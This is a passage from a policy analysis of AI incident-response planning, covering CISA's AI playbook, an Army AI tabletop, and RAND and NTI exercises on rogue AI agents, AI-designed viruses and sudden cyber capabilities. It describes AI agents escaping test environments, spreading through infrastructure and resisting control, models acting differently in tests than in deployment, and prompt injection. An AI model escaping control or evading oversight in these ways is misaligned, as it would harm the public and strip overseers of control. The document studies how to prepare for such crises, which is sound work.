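Lucas also questioned whether an AI security incident differs much from any other. Other participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system needs its own playbook. Lucas is probably right about many attacks. For example, a bank's procedures for leaked customer records still apply when the leak comes through an AI assistant. The investigation is harder, because engineers have to work out why the model behaved as it did, but the bank needs to warn the same people. His argument is weaker for dangers that come from a model's capabilities, and the playbook barely covers those.

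### Incidents outside the definition

The playbook bases its definition of an AI cybersecurity incident on computer security. Such an incident is an event that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that depend on it, or of the information they hold. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that the system works when users need it.

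| Event | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes. The weights were confidential |
| Hidden instructions make an AI assistant leak customer records | Yes. The attacker has tampered with the system's behaviour and taken data |
| A developer's test reveals that a model could help someone make a biological weapon | No. Nobody has broken into anything and the model works normally |
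| A customer uses a model to plan a fraud or a terrorist attack | Usually not. A jailbreak is a borderline case, since it could count as tampering |
| A customer uses a model to break into a hospital's network | The hospital has had an incident, but the developer's own system may be unharmed |
| An AI agent ignores its operators' instructions | Only if it also damages systems, disrupts them or gains access that it should not have |

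The definition fully covers only one of the four kinds of incident that a frontier developer has to rehearse, the theft of weights. It leaves out most misuse and the discovery of a dangerous capability, and it covers a loss of control only when the system does the kind of damage that a hacker might do. An AI system can be dangerous even if it is secure in all three senses, meaning that its data is confidential, it has not been altered and it is available. For example, such a system could give a paying customer accurate instructions for making a pathogen.

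The narrow definition is defensible. CISA is a cyber agency with no special expertise in biology. The 2015 act protects the sharing of cyber threat information, so a company that sent CISA an alarming result from a biology test could not count on the same protection. A definition that covered every harmful use of AI might also bring the agency more reports than it could handle. But a company that relied only on the playbook for reporting to the government would have no procedure for some of the worst cases.

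### Whether the channel still works

It is unclear whether companies still use the playbook in late 2026, or how much of the JCDC remains. CISA published the playbook on 14 January 2025, six days before a new administration took office. It called the playbook a "living document" and promised regular updates, but has since lost many of the people who would have made them.

The JCDC had few federal employees and depended on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and manage relations with other agencies. In July 2025 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security had failed to renew a contract in time. As a result, the number of contractors from one supplier fell from more than 100 to 10. CISA could keep those 10 only through two-week extensions until the end of September.

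CISA as a whole also shrank, losing about a third of its staff between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024) reported that Lisa Einstein, who facilitated the first AI exercise, took that post in the summer of 2024. She left in 2025 and the agency had not replaced her. CISA was not among the first agencies to receive access to Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with, which the playbook was supposed to settle.

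The legal protection is also insecure. Congress let the 2015 act lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, then extended it temporarily. Eric Geller of Cybersecurity Dive reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026) that in November 2026 associations of infrastructure operators were asking for a ten-year renewal.

Meanwhile the government has been setting up other channels:

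- **An information-sharing centre for the AI industry.** In February 2026 a CISA official told Cybersecurity Dive that the plan for this centre was still a draft memo with no timeline.
- **Gold Eagle.** This clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that involve AI came out of an executive order of 2 June 2026. The Treasury oversees it, with CISA and the Department of War as partners, according to ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026).
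- **The Super Intelligence Force.** President Trump announced this task force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators. CISA has no visible part in it, as Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out.

Gold Eagle is the closest of the three to a working replacement, but it is meant for sharing flaws that need fixing. A developer that discovers an intruder copying its weights needs a person who will answer at night and can call the FBI and the company's cloud provider.

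CISA has not given up the role. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, insisted in June that the agency was ready to help carry out the executive order, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and it planned to hire more than 300 people. In an October strategic plan, it promised deeper partnerships (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). The JCDC may therefore recover. Until then, a company whose response plan includes the playbook's contact details should test them. An exercise could include an inject in which nobody at the JCDC replies for a day.

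### The Army asks industry for help

The US Army held its "AI Table Top Exercise 2.0" at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Senior executives from 14 technology companies attended the half-day event, along with officers from US Cyber Command and Army Cyber Command. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) named 12 of the companies: Amazon Web Services, Booz Allen Hamilton, CrowdStrike, Darktrace, Google, Mattermost Federal, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Veria Labs and Wiz. The other two asked to remain anonymous. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk, was not among those named.

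The Special Competitive Studies Project, a research organisation that studies technology and national security, designed the scenario. It is set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war. The enemy uses AI to attack the Army's networks continuously, and the attacks adapt to each defence faster than people can respond. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the Army asked the executives to suggest AI agents that could improve its defences, and ways to protect a mixture of old and new systems that do not work well together.

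Despite its name, the event was closer to a seminar or workshop in FEMA's scheme than to a tabletop. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes how each executive offered suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials. The executives did not play the roles they would have in such a war, and nobody tested an existing response plan. The first exercise in the series, in September 2025, was also a way to get advice. About 15 chief executives attended, and it led to a programme for adopting AI in areas such as budgeting and supply chains.

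The Army wanted products it could buy quickly, but Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said he had written down 19 points, on matters such as staffing, organisation and policy, and that none was a product. The Army plans to have two cyber defence units test AI tools, and to run pilots lasting 30 to 90 days. Several of the participating companies sell such tools, so their advice that the Army needs more automation is weak evidence that it does. The group also discussed how defenders might lure and mislead an enemy's AI agents.

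Eubank most stressed the finding that the Army had not decided how much risk to accept from its own AI agents. The Army now uses AI mainly to detect intruders, and people decide how to respond. Eubank asked his staff to develop a "risk acceptance continuum", a policy that would let agents act with less human approval as the threat grows. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the Army might tolerate more risk in a conflict than in peacetime.

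CISA's exercises treated AI mainly as a target for attackers, while the Army's treated it as a weapon for the attacker and a tool for the defender. Neither centred on an AI system that causes the crisis by itself, although the Army's proposed policy makes that possibility more important. An attack fast enough to justify giving agents more freedom would also leave their supervisors less time to notice a mistake. An agent that wrongly cut off a headquarters from its network could cause the disruption the enemy wanted. The trials in the two units might show how often agents make such errors, which executives in a seminar can't establish.

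## RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents

In 2025 RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, ran an exercise in which AI systems cause the crisis. Players advise the president on a deadly cyberattack that nobody can trace. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents carried it out and are spreading through the world's computers with nobody directing them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months beginning that spring.

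### The "Day After" method

RAND first used this format for exercises on nuclear proliferation, the subject of *"The Day After..." Study* by Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), and adapted it to computer attacks in 1995.

In the current version, 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security, for two hours. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who convenes the meeting. Each player represents the interests of one office but need not imitate the person who holds it. Players need no preparation. The story is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics, technology and known security weaknesses are much the same as today unless the scenario changes them.

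Play has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the committee on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. Players ask questions, then discuss what the government should aim for and which actions to recommend. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the expert briefs them again. The facilitator then asks the players to judge their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to identify what the government could have done beforehand.

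A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts later compare the notes from all the runs. They look for key issues (the judgements that players' recommendations depended on), capabilities the players wished the government had, and playbooks that need to be written. For example, a player might want to ground every delivery drone in California when nobody knows whether the government can. The key issue would be which machines officials can switch off separately, the missing capability would be a way to do so, and the missing playbook would set out who calls the manufacturers and in what order. Notetakers also record needs that players only imply, so the findings depend partly on the notetakers' judgement.

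RAND used the players to find out what an incident response plan should contain. It had no existing plan to test, unlike an AI developer that rehearses its own plan to see whether it works.

RAND chose games because of the uncertainty about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many researchers define as AI that can match people at every intellectual task. Smith and colleagues expect AGI to have large effects that are hard to foresee, so the US government will probably make much of its policy in response to crises. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, compare this with the attacks of September 11, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the trends behind those events beforehand but had mostly not planned for the worst outcomes. A numerical model requires some idea of which factors matter and how they affect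 one another, whereas a game can help researchers discover them. Keeping the exercise short lets RAND repeat it with many kinds of people, but players have no time to check the law or call an agency, as real officials would.

By October 2025, the team had run nine scenarios in the series a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. By August 2026, RAND reported "hundreds" of simulations on its web page *"Day After" AGI Games*. Other scenarios include an AI-designed virus and a sudden cyber capability.

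### Turn 1: an attack with no known author

The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with 26 people dead in Los Angeles. Cyberattacks have hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks in other countries. The government cannot tell who is responsible. It is considering military action against the states it suspects and a shutdown of digital systems in case AI agents are involved.

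Every group argued about the culprit, because the answer changed what players wanted to do.

| If the attacker is | Players would | China would be |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | The enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A desirable member of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks fast enough to stop it spreading | An essential partner |

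Players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China and, in the same week, ask it for close cooperation against an AI agent. A coalition against terrorists and a joint lockdown of networks seem easier to combine, since both would benefit from Chinese help. The most serious mistakes are therefore those that misjudge China's role. If officials blame China for an AI agent's attack, they risk a war and lose a partner they need while the agent keeps spreading. If they cooperate with China and it is the attacker, they may show it how they defend their networks and leave Taiwan exposed.

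Waiting for proof would avoid both mistakes, but it makes sense only while the damage during the wait is smaller than the likely damage from a wrong choice. Players could estimate neither. They also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards aggressive and disruptive measures.

Uncertainty about the culprit can have the opposite effect. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put policymakers through similar crises with human attackers. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, the resulting study by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, reports that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025). One participant wanted to "hurry up and wait", stalling for time while also taking forceful action.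 The study concludes from these games that policymakers have no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict.

RAND had reached a similar finding 30 years earlier. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) describe six exercises held between January and June 1995 about a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia. They concluded that the United States might not know when a computer attack was under way, who was attacking or how. A rogue AI agent adds to this attribution problem a suspect that no government can threaten or negotiate with in the usual way.

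The players in 2025 also looked for no-regret actions, steps worth taking whatever the cause of the crisis turns out to be. They identified these:

- Strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, such as command and communications systems.
- Isolate data centres that the attacker may have compromised.
- Draw up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

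"No-regret" is a slightly misleading name, because it refers only to uncertainty about the attacker. Isolating a data centre would still cut off any hospitals and banks that rely on it, and players admitted they did not know how much their emergency measures would harm the economy and society. Strengthening a power company's defences can also take months. Most of these steps would work much better if the government started them before an attack.

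### Turn 2: the agents are spreading

A week later in the scenario, the committee receives confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have no known motives and do not communicate.

Many players thought the government might now find it nearly impossible to respond effectively. Every group wanted to attack the agents, but none knew how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players also wanted to understand a rogue agent's motives and psychology better, partly so they could try to communicate with it.

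Players disagreed most clearly about the public's role. Two groups discussed how people would react, and some players wanted to organise something like civil defence, with civilians destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government needed to have a message prepared.

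In every group, at least some players argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI, and wanted a plan to keep research and development going during the crisis. This could conflict with their wish to isolate suspect data centres, because those data centres might also be running the defensive systems. A playbook would have to specify which data centres stay on and who checks that they are clean.

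### What the players lacked

Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that players asked for. Several overlap, and the table below combines them.

| What players wanted | Why | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown of machines and infrastructure | To stop the spread without switching everything off | All four |
| Rapid analysis and attribution of AI attacks | To learn who owns the agents and whether the attack was an accident | All four |
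| A way to counterattack | To isolate or destroy the agents | All four |
| Backups for finance, food, health care and other essential services | To restart services that are beyond repair | All four |
| A back channel to China and plans for wider diplomacy | To coordinate a response within days | All four |
| A plan to continue AI research under attack | To develop AI defences | All four, from at least some players |
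| Public messaging | To prevent panic and guide volunteers | Two |
| Secure communications | To reach companies and allies if the agents control the telephone network | One |
| Options for deterring other states | To stop them exploiting the crisis | Not specified |
| Rules of engagement for AI agents | To decide in advance how to deal with a new kind of opponent | Not specified |

From these, Smith and colleagues single out rapid analysis, resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan as the main priorities.

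Rapid analysis means quickly capturing a copy of the AI system, working out what it can do and where it came from, and designing countermeasures. Players doubted that the government could do this alone, since most of the experts work for AI companies. The government also depends on private network owners to tell it what the agents are doing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another RAND scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it. Those players had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they too wanted the government to understand frontier AI better.

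The second priority, resilient infrastructure, covers backups and secure communications. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that "many participants" wanted secure communications, but in their detailed account they report this from only one run. Secure communications may deserve more attention than that suggests, because nearly everything else the players wanted requires officials to reach companies and allies. In Cyber Storm IX, CISA's 2024 exercise, some organisations lost their main communication channel and had no documented backup.

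A response plan would tell officials how to find, track and shut down compromised systems. Players did not know whether the government could order a coordinated shutdown. They had no list of the infrastructure most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. Many robots come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. Some players wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines, because an attacker who controls a machine's software might disable a software-based switch. Two groups that worked backwards from the crisis also worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

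The 1995 players were more sceptical about shutdowns. They broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would be an ineffective defence, and some doubted it was possible during a crisis. They preferred a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a core of systems, rules and incentives that would keep the country running through an attack. The 2025 groups also wanted backups, but they faced an attacker that spreads by itself, which makes disconnecting machines more attractive. Neither set of exercises could show whether a shutdown would work.

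### How much four runs can show

The four runs had 50 players in total, including 17 current or former government officials. Seven of these officials had been principals (senior decision-makers) and ten had been staff. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. All 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials, compared with one of the 12 in the third run, where nine players were junior analysts.

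Such different groups asked for many of the same things, which is somewhat reassuring. However, Smith and colleagues do not compare the officials' answers with the analysts', so it is unclear whether people who have held these posts would act differently from people who only imagine holding them. RAND also chose many of the players for their work on AI or their interest in it. A real committee would probably include people who had thought much less about AI and might be slower to believe that an AI agent was responsible.

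RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible for collecting ideas, but it makes the runs less useful as repetitions of one experiment. For comparison, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to explore three hypotheses about emerging technologies and nuclear stability. RAND's four runs are too few for that sort of analysis.

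The designers also decided that AI agents were responsible for the attack. Smith and colleagues write that the team "chose to lean into" loss of control because the potential harm is so large, although it is unclear how such a crisis would arise. The exercise therefore provides no evidence that AI agents are likely to launch such an attack. Agents broke out of companies' test environments in 2026, but four discussions in 2025 could not have predicted this. The runs also do not show that investigators could identify a rogue agent within a week, since RAND wrote the answer into the scenario.

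The main finding is also partly a product of the design. RAND withheld the attacker's identity, gave players options that depended on it, and found that they wanted to know who the attacker was. Designers with a different purpose can avoid this problem by identifying the attacker. According to the Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017), the organisers told players who was behind every attack, sacrificing some realism to explore a different question. They also warn that games are "a moment in time with a small sample of the population".

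The exercise was more informative in showing that the preferred responses conflicted and that players could still name some steps that did not depend on who the culprit was. The CSIS games and the 1995 exercises support the view that uncertainty about an attacker causes serious trouble, but neither tested the choice between fighting China and seeking its help against an AI.

The list of missing capabilities is weaker evidence about what the government should buy, because players had no budget and never had to choose between a laboratory for analysing AI agents and backup systems for hospitals. RAND planned to repeat the scenario with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as rapid attribution, to see whether they helped. RAND could also have investigators report that they are 70% sure an AI agent is responsible while one agency still blames China, so that players have to act on the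 kind of evidence a real committee is likely to get.

### Planning for loss of control

A separate RAND study of emergency planning, by Somani and colleagues, gives some reason to take the players' complaints seriously. Somani and colleagues found that early warning depends mainly on AI developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, which is roughly the situation the players faced in turn 2. The study recommends that developers set clear rules for escalating an alarm and hold regular exercises to test them. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and track computing resources.

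Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework covers the response once an emergency has begun, not the detection and verification that occupied RAND's players for all of turn 1. It concentrates on matching the response to the type of incident. In an accidental loss of control, for example, AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash. In an adversarial case, where an AI system resists attempts to control it and adapts to them, he recommends that officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

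The agents in RAND's scenario have no known motives, so officials might struggle to tell which case they faced. Circuit breakers could still help, because they react to what a system does, regardless of who is behind it. A water company's pumps could disconnect from the internet after a burst of abnormal commands, whether Chinese hackers or an AI agent sent them. The main danger is a false alarm. Gruetzemacher considers automatic cut-offs generally unsuitable for widespread shutdowns of critical infrastructure, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

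The players' ideas for a counterattack cover almost the full range of severity in this framework. Isolating one data centre is in its mildest class of measures. The most severe class includes shutting down electricity supplies, and Gruetzemacher suggests that an electromagnetic pulse could have a similar effect. Michael Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, examines the extreme options in a preliminary study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which covers electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools for use against a rogue system. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult. Partial disruption would be easier, but the agents would probably continue to spread.

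Backups therefore matter even if they do nothing to stop the agents. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown in time if they expect the country to survive it, and gives priority to backups for food, medicine and electricity. Backups also address the players' uncertainty about the side effects of their measures. A government could start preparing them without knowing whether the attacker would be a state, a terrorist group or an AI.

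Washington probably had no plan for any of this when the exercises took place. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, described the administration's AI Action Plan as an ambitious foundation but a "high-level blueprint", with open questions about how agencies would carry it out and under what authority. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. If the two governments set up the back channel that RAND's players wanted, they could use it to rehearse a joint lockdown and find out who in each government can order a data centre offline and how long that takes.

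## RAND's exercises on an AI-designed virus and a sudden cyber capability

RAND has also used the two-turn "Day After" format for crises in which AI gives somebody a new weapon. In its Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. In Cyber Surprise, China fields an AI system for cyber operations that outclasses American defences. Both scenarios matter to AI developers because a developer's own tests may give the first sign that such a weapon is possible, and the developer then has to decide whom to tell.

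### Viral Uplift

"Uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using an AI model. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants, who were senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. Robot Insurgency had fewer than half as many runs and players, so agreement between groups is somewhat stronger evidence here.

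In the scenario, the virus is spreading around the world, and several governments and non-state groups are racing to obtain similar weapons. The pandemic calls for hospital beds, vaccines and shared virus samples, while the weapons race calls for spying, pressure on other governments and perhaps threats of force. These responses can conflict, because the United States may need samples from a country it suspects of building a weapon.

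Players' recommendations depended on how they judged a few disputed questions. One was whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer for biological threats. A force multiplier makes existing work faster or cheaper, so the government could expand the defences it already has, such as watching known groups and stockpiling drugs. A game changer makes new kinds of weapon possible, so stockpiles against known diseases might be useless.

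Players also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Accidents are an argument for restriction because they can happen to well-meaning scientists whom the police aren't watching. But restrictions don't stop developers who ignore them or people who already have an open-weight model. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a brief summary of the exercise, players thought that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible and that the government needed both approaches.

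Deterrence also required players to consider how far another state could go towards such a weapon before the United States threatened it or used force. With nuclear weapons, officials can look for enrichment plants and test explosions. But a vaccine programme and a biological weapons programme can use much of the same equipment and the same AI models, so it would be harder to tell when a state had reached that point.

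The last dispute was over how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. In a pandemic, restrictions can also harm security, because models that help design viruses can help design vaccines. A government that cut off access to these models in the first week might slow its own scientists.

### Why early warning came first

Players wanted better monitoring of who was acquiring these weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. Their highest priority was biological surveillance and early warning, which means looking for unusual diseases in places such as hospitals, farms and sewage.

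Early warning probably ranked first because it is useful however the other disputes are settled. Surveillance can detect a new virus whether a terrorist, a government or a careless laboratory released it, and whether or not AI greatly changed the threat. It also has fewer side effects than isolating a data centre.

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tabletop exercise on an engineered virus, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit in Washington, held with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In the scenario, cases worldwide rise from 54,712 on 15 July 2026 to 363,333 on 12 August, doubling about every ten days. At that rate, a warning 20 days before 15 July would have reached governments when there were about 14,000 cases, about a quarter as many.

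Early figures can also lead officials to badly underestimate how deadly a disease is. On the scenario's first date, 821 people have died, or 1.5% of known cases. By August 2027, 60 million have died among 857 million cases, or 7%. Some of that increase probably comes from the delay between infection and death, and some from hospitals running out of ventilators. The numbers come from a model built for the scenario, but the delay between infection and death occurs in real epidemics too.

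AI may improve surveillance. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI can spot unusual patterns in scattered human, animal and plant health data, and can help determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. However, surveillance detects a virus only after its release, and it saves lives only if officials can act on the warning. Britain entered 2020 with no plan for mass testing, so an extra month's notice would have helped it less than it would have helped a country with laboratories and contact tracers ready.

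### The Munich exercise

The NTI exercise had 14 participants and three turns. In its scenario, a well-funded extremist group with trained scientists poses as a biotechnology startup to buy what it needs. The group uses biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data for designing proteins and other biological systems. In the second turn, investigators identify the group. In the third, set a year later, a vaccine is reaching the public, and the participants become members of an international commission that must recommend how to prevent another attack.

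The outbreak was mainly the background to a policy discussion about how the tools work, what new risks they create and how to control them. RAND's players, by contrast, had to advise a president during the crisis.

Even so, participants in the two exercises reached similar conclusions about the threat. The Munich participants thought existing security arrangements could not handle AI-enabled biological weapons, and none supported waiting to see what happened. They wanted governments to intervene at several points, including supply chains and financial transactions, and to treat states, sophisticated groups and less capable people differently. This is close to the view that a government needs to both restrict models and pursue dangerous actors.

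They also addressed whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer. In their view, it both lowers the barriers for less skilled people and raises the ceiling on how much harm an expert could do. A government can examine these effects separately, and one may arrive before the other. Participants broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated actors could currently make the virus in the scenario. Some stressed that attackers would still need materials and practical laboratory skills, which AI advice doesn't supply. One suggested that AI might help non-state groups more with attack and states more with defence, since states willing to build such weapons mostly have the experts already.

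The clearest difference was in what the participants wanted first. RAND's players chose early warning. The Munich participants chose managed access, in which developers check who users are and why they want a tool before letting them use its most powerful functions. The questions explain much of this. RAND asked how to cope with a virus that was already loose, and NTI asked how to stop people from misusing design tools. Participants rated the proposals for effectiveness, feasibility and the likely cost to science:

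- **Managed access** scored moderate to high on effectiveness. Participants considered it feasible and unlikely to hold back research if designers did it well, although several worried about scientists in poorer regions losing access.
- **Built-in screening**, in which a tool checks its own designs for signs of danger, scored medium to high on effectiveness but only medium on feasibility. One participant said that current screening tools "aren't very good".
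- **Incentives** also had support. A funding agency could, for example, make grants conditional on following biosecurity rules.

Some developers already practise managed access. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had announced that its model Claude successfully designed proteins against 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic does not make protein design and other research biology capabilities generally available in its most capable model. Academic developers may find this harder to do, because universities value open publication and anyone can run a published tool without asking its author.

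Participants also thought that the people who build design tools should lead in setting standards, as companies that make synthetic DNA had done with voluntary screening of orders. This recommendation needs some caution because two of the 14 participants came from Twist Bioscience, a DNA company, and none came from a frontier AI developer. The DNA companies' example is encouraging, but participants noted that many legitimate firms in the biotechnology supply chain cannot afford to detect attempts to evade their controls. Those firms could leave gaps in a voluntary standard even if other suppliers were careful.

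### Cyber Surprise and the disclosure dilemma

RAND published its report on Cyber Surprise in March 2026. In this scenario, unlike in Robot Insurgency, officials know who has the dangerous system. China has it, and American defences cannot keep up. The officials must decide what to do with that knowledge and, above all, whom to tell.

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, learns that the Chinese system has found a flaw in software used by power companies. If the government warns the companies, they can fix the flaw. But the warning may reveal how the agency found out, and China could close off that source. China might even use its access before the companies finish their repairs. If the government says nothing, it can keep watching, but the companies remain exposed to an attack that officials knew was possible.

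The United States faced a similar choice over a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which the NSA used for spying and kept secret for years. The NSA told Microsoft only after discovering that somebody had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. By May, criminals and spies had the tool too, and the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers in English hospitals that still had not installed the fix.

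An AI system that finds flaws quickly makes the dilemma worse. Officials may know only that the system is very good, and a power company can't tell from such a general warning what to repair. Officials may also learn about new flaws faster than companies can fix the old ones. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a RAND report on how governments should decide about new AI cyber capabilities, recommends more resilient infrastructure and the careful use of AI in defence. These measures avoid much of this difficulty because officials could justify either one without revealing what they know about China's new system. Both take time, though, and a government that starts after the surprise will still have to choose whom to warn.

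Legislators have practised similar crises. On 21 July 2026, CSIS, the think tank behind the cyber games in the previous section, held a tabletop for members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CSIS, *Red Kraken*). One scenario included an AI-assisted misinformation campaign, and the last involved prompt injection, in which attackers trick an AI system into following malicious instructions (Defense One, 2026). Representative Michael McCaul told Defense One that his committee had received extensive briefings on Anthropic's Mythos model, and judged that China was "three to five months behind us". His estimate suggests that a developer's head start might be short, though it is only one politician's view.

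### The Sunnylands retreat

RAND ran a simulated crisis, probably a version of its Cyber Surprise scenario, with people who might face such a crisis themselves. The exercise was part of a retreat that RAND held with Sunnylands, a conference centre in Rancho Mirage, California, from 7 to 9 May 2026. The participants, who had to respond in real time, included senior national security officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff from both parties, researchers, and leaders from several of the most advanced AI companies.

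The guest list was the most valuable part. Players in RAND's earlier exercises had kept asking for the expertise of AI companies, and at Sunnylands the companies' leaders were there to provide it. An official could ask how sure a company was of a test result, and an executive could ask which agency would decide what happened next. These questions had become practical a few weeks earlier, when Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking ability.

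Sunnylands (2026) reported shared concerns about how fast capabilities were advancing and whether existing systems could keep up. The discussions were off the record, and the organisers did not publish what the players decided. The executives probably spoke more freely about their own models in private, but companies and agencies that were not invited cannot learn from the players' answers. Secrecy caused the same problem for British councils after Cygnus. The organisers could have published, without attribution, the questions that nobody could answer.

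### Whom a developer should tell, when, and with what evidence

A developer that finds a dangerous capability also faces this dilemma, but it has information that the government lacks. The choice is largely up to the developer. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense points out that no federal framework requires developers to evaluate biological risks before they release a model. CISA's playbook for reporting AI incidents doesn't cover alarming results from a company's own tests.

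The choice of recipient matters. In April 2026, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to Mythos, while CISA did not and the White House was still negotiating, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The agency best placed to judge a hacking capability may not be the one that warns hospitals about it. A company needs to know what each recipient could do and what might go wrong.

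| Recipient | What it could do | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department's testing institute | Repeat the test and check the result | It cannot fix software or prepare hospitals |
| The NSA | Compare the finding with foreign intelligence and protect military networks | It may want the capability for its own spying |
| CISA | Warn utilities, hospitals and other operators | Staff cuts may have weakened it |
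| Software makers | Fix flaws that the model has found | A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was |
| Suppliers of synthetic DNA | Check suspicious orders more closely | A detailed warning could help someone make a weapon |

The right time to disclose a dangerous AI capability depends on whether it is cyber or biological. Companies can fix many software flaws within weeks, so a developer might first tell the software makers in confidence, then a wider group once the fixes are ready. Biological dangers have no equivalent fix, and in the Munich scenario a vaccine took about a year to reach the public even with help from AI. If a foreign rival is only three to five months behind, the government needs to hear about a biological capability as early as possible. But fewer people should see the details, because that information would remain dangerous for much longer.

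An early warning may be wrong because a test can overstate a model's ability, and officials who receive several false alarms may ignore the next one. This is a good reason to label the first message as provisional and send it to very few people, but not to wait for certainty. The company can withdraw a private message with little harm if the result doesn't hold up, but it can't recover months when officials might have prepared.

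Officials also need to be able to check what a company tells them. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, players faced this problem with a company that claimed to have built AGI. The company had a motive to exaggerate because it was also asking Washington for support. Girven listed "credible technical verification" among the needs those runs exposed. A developer with a dangerous model can also have mixed motives, because a frightening result is good publicity for the model's capabilities but may delay a profitable release.

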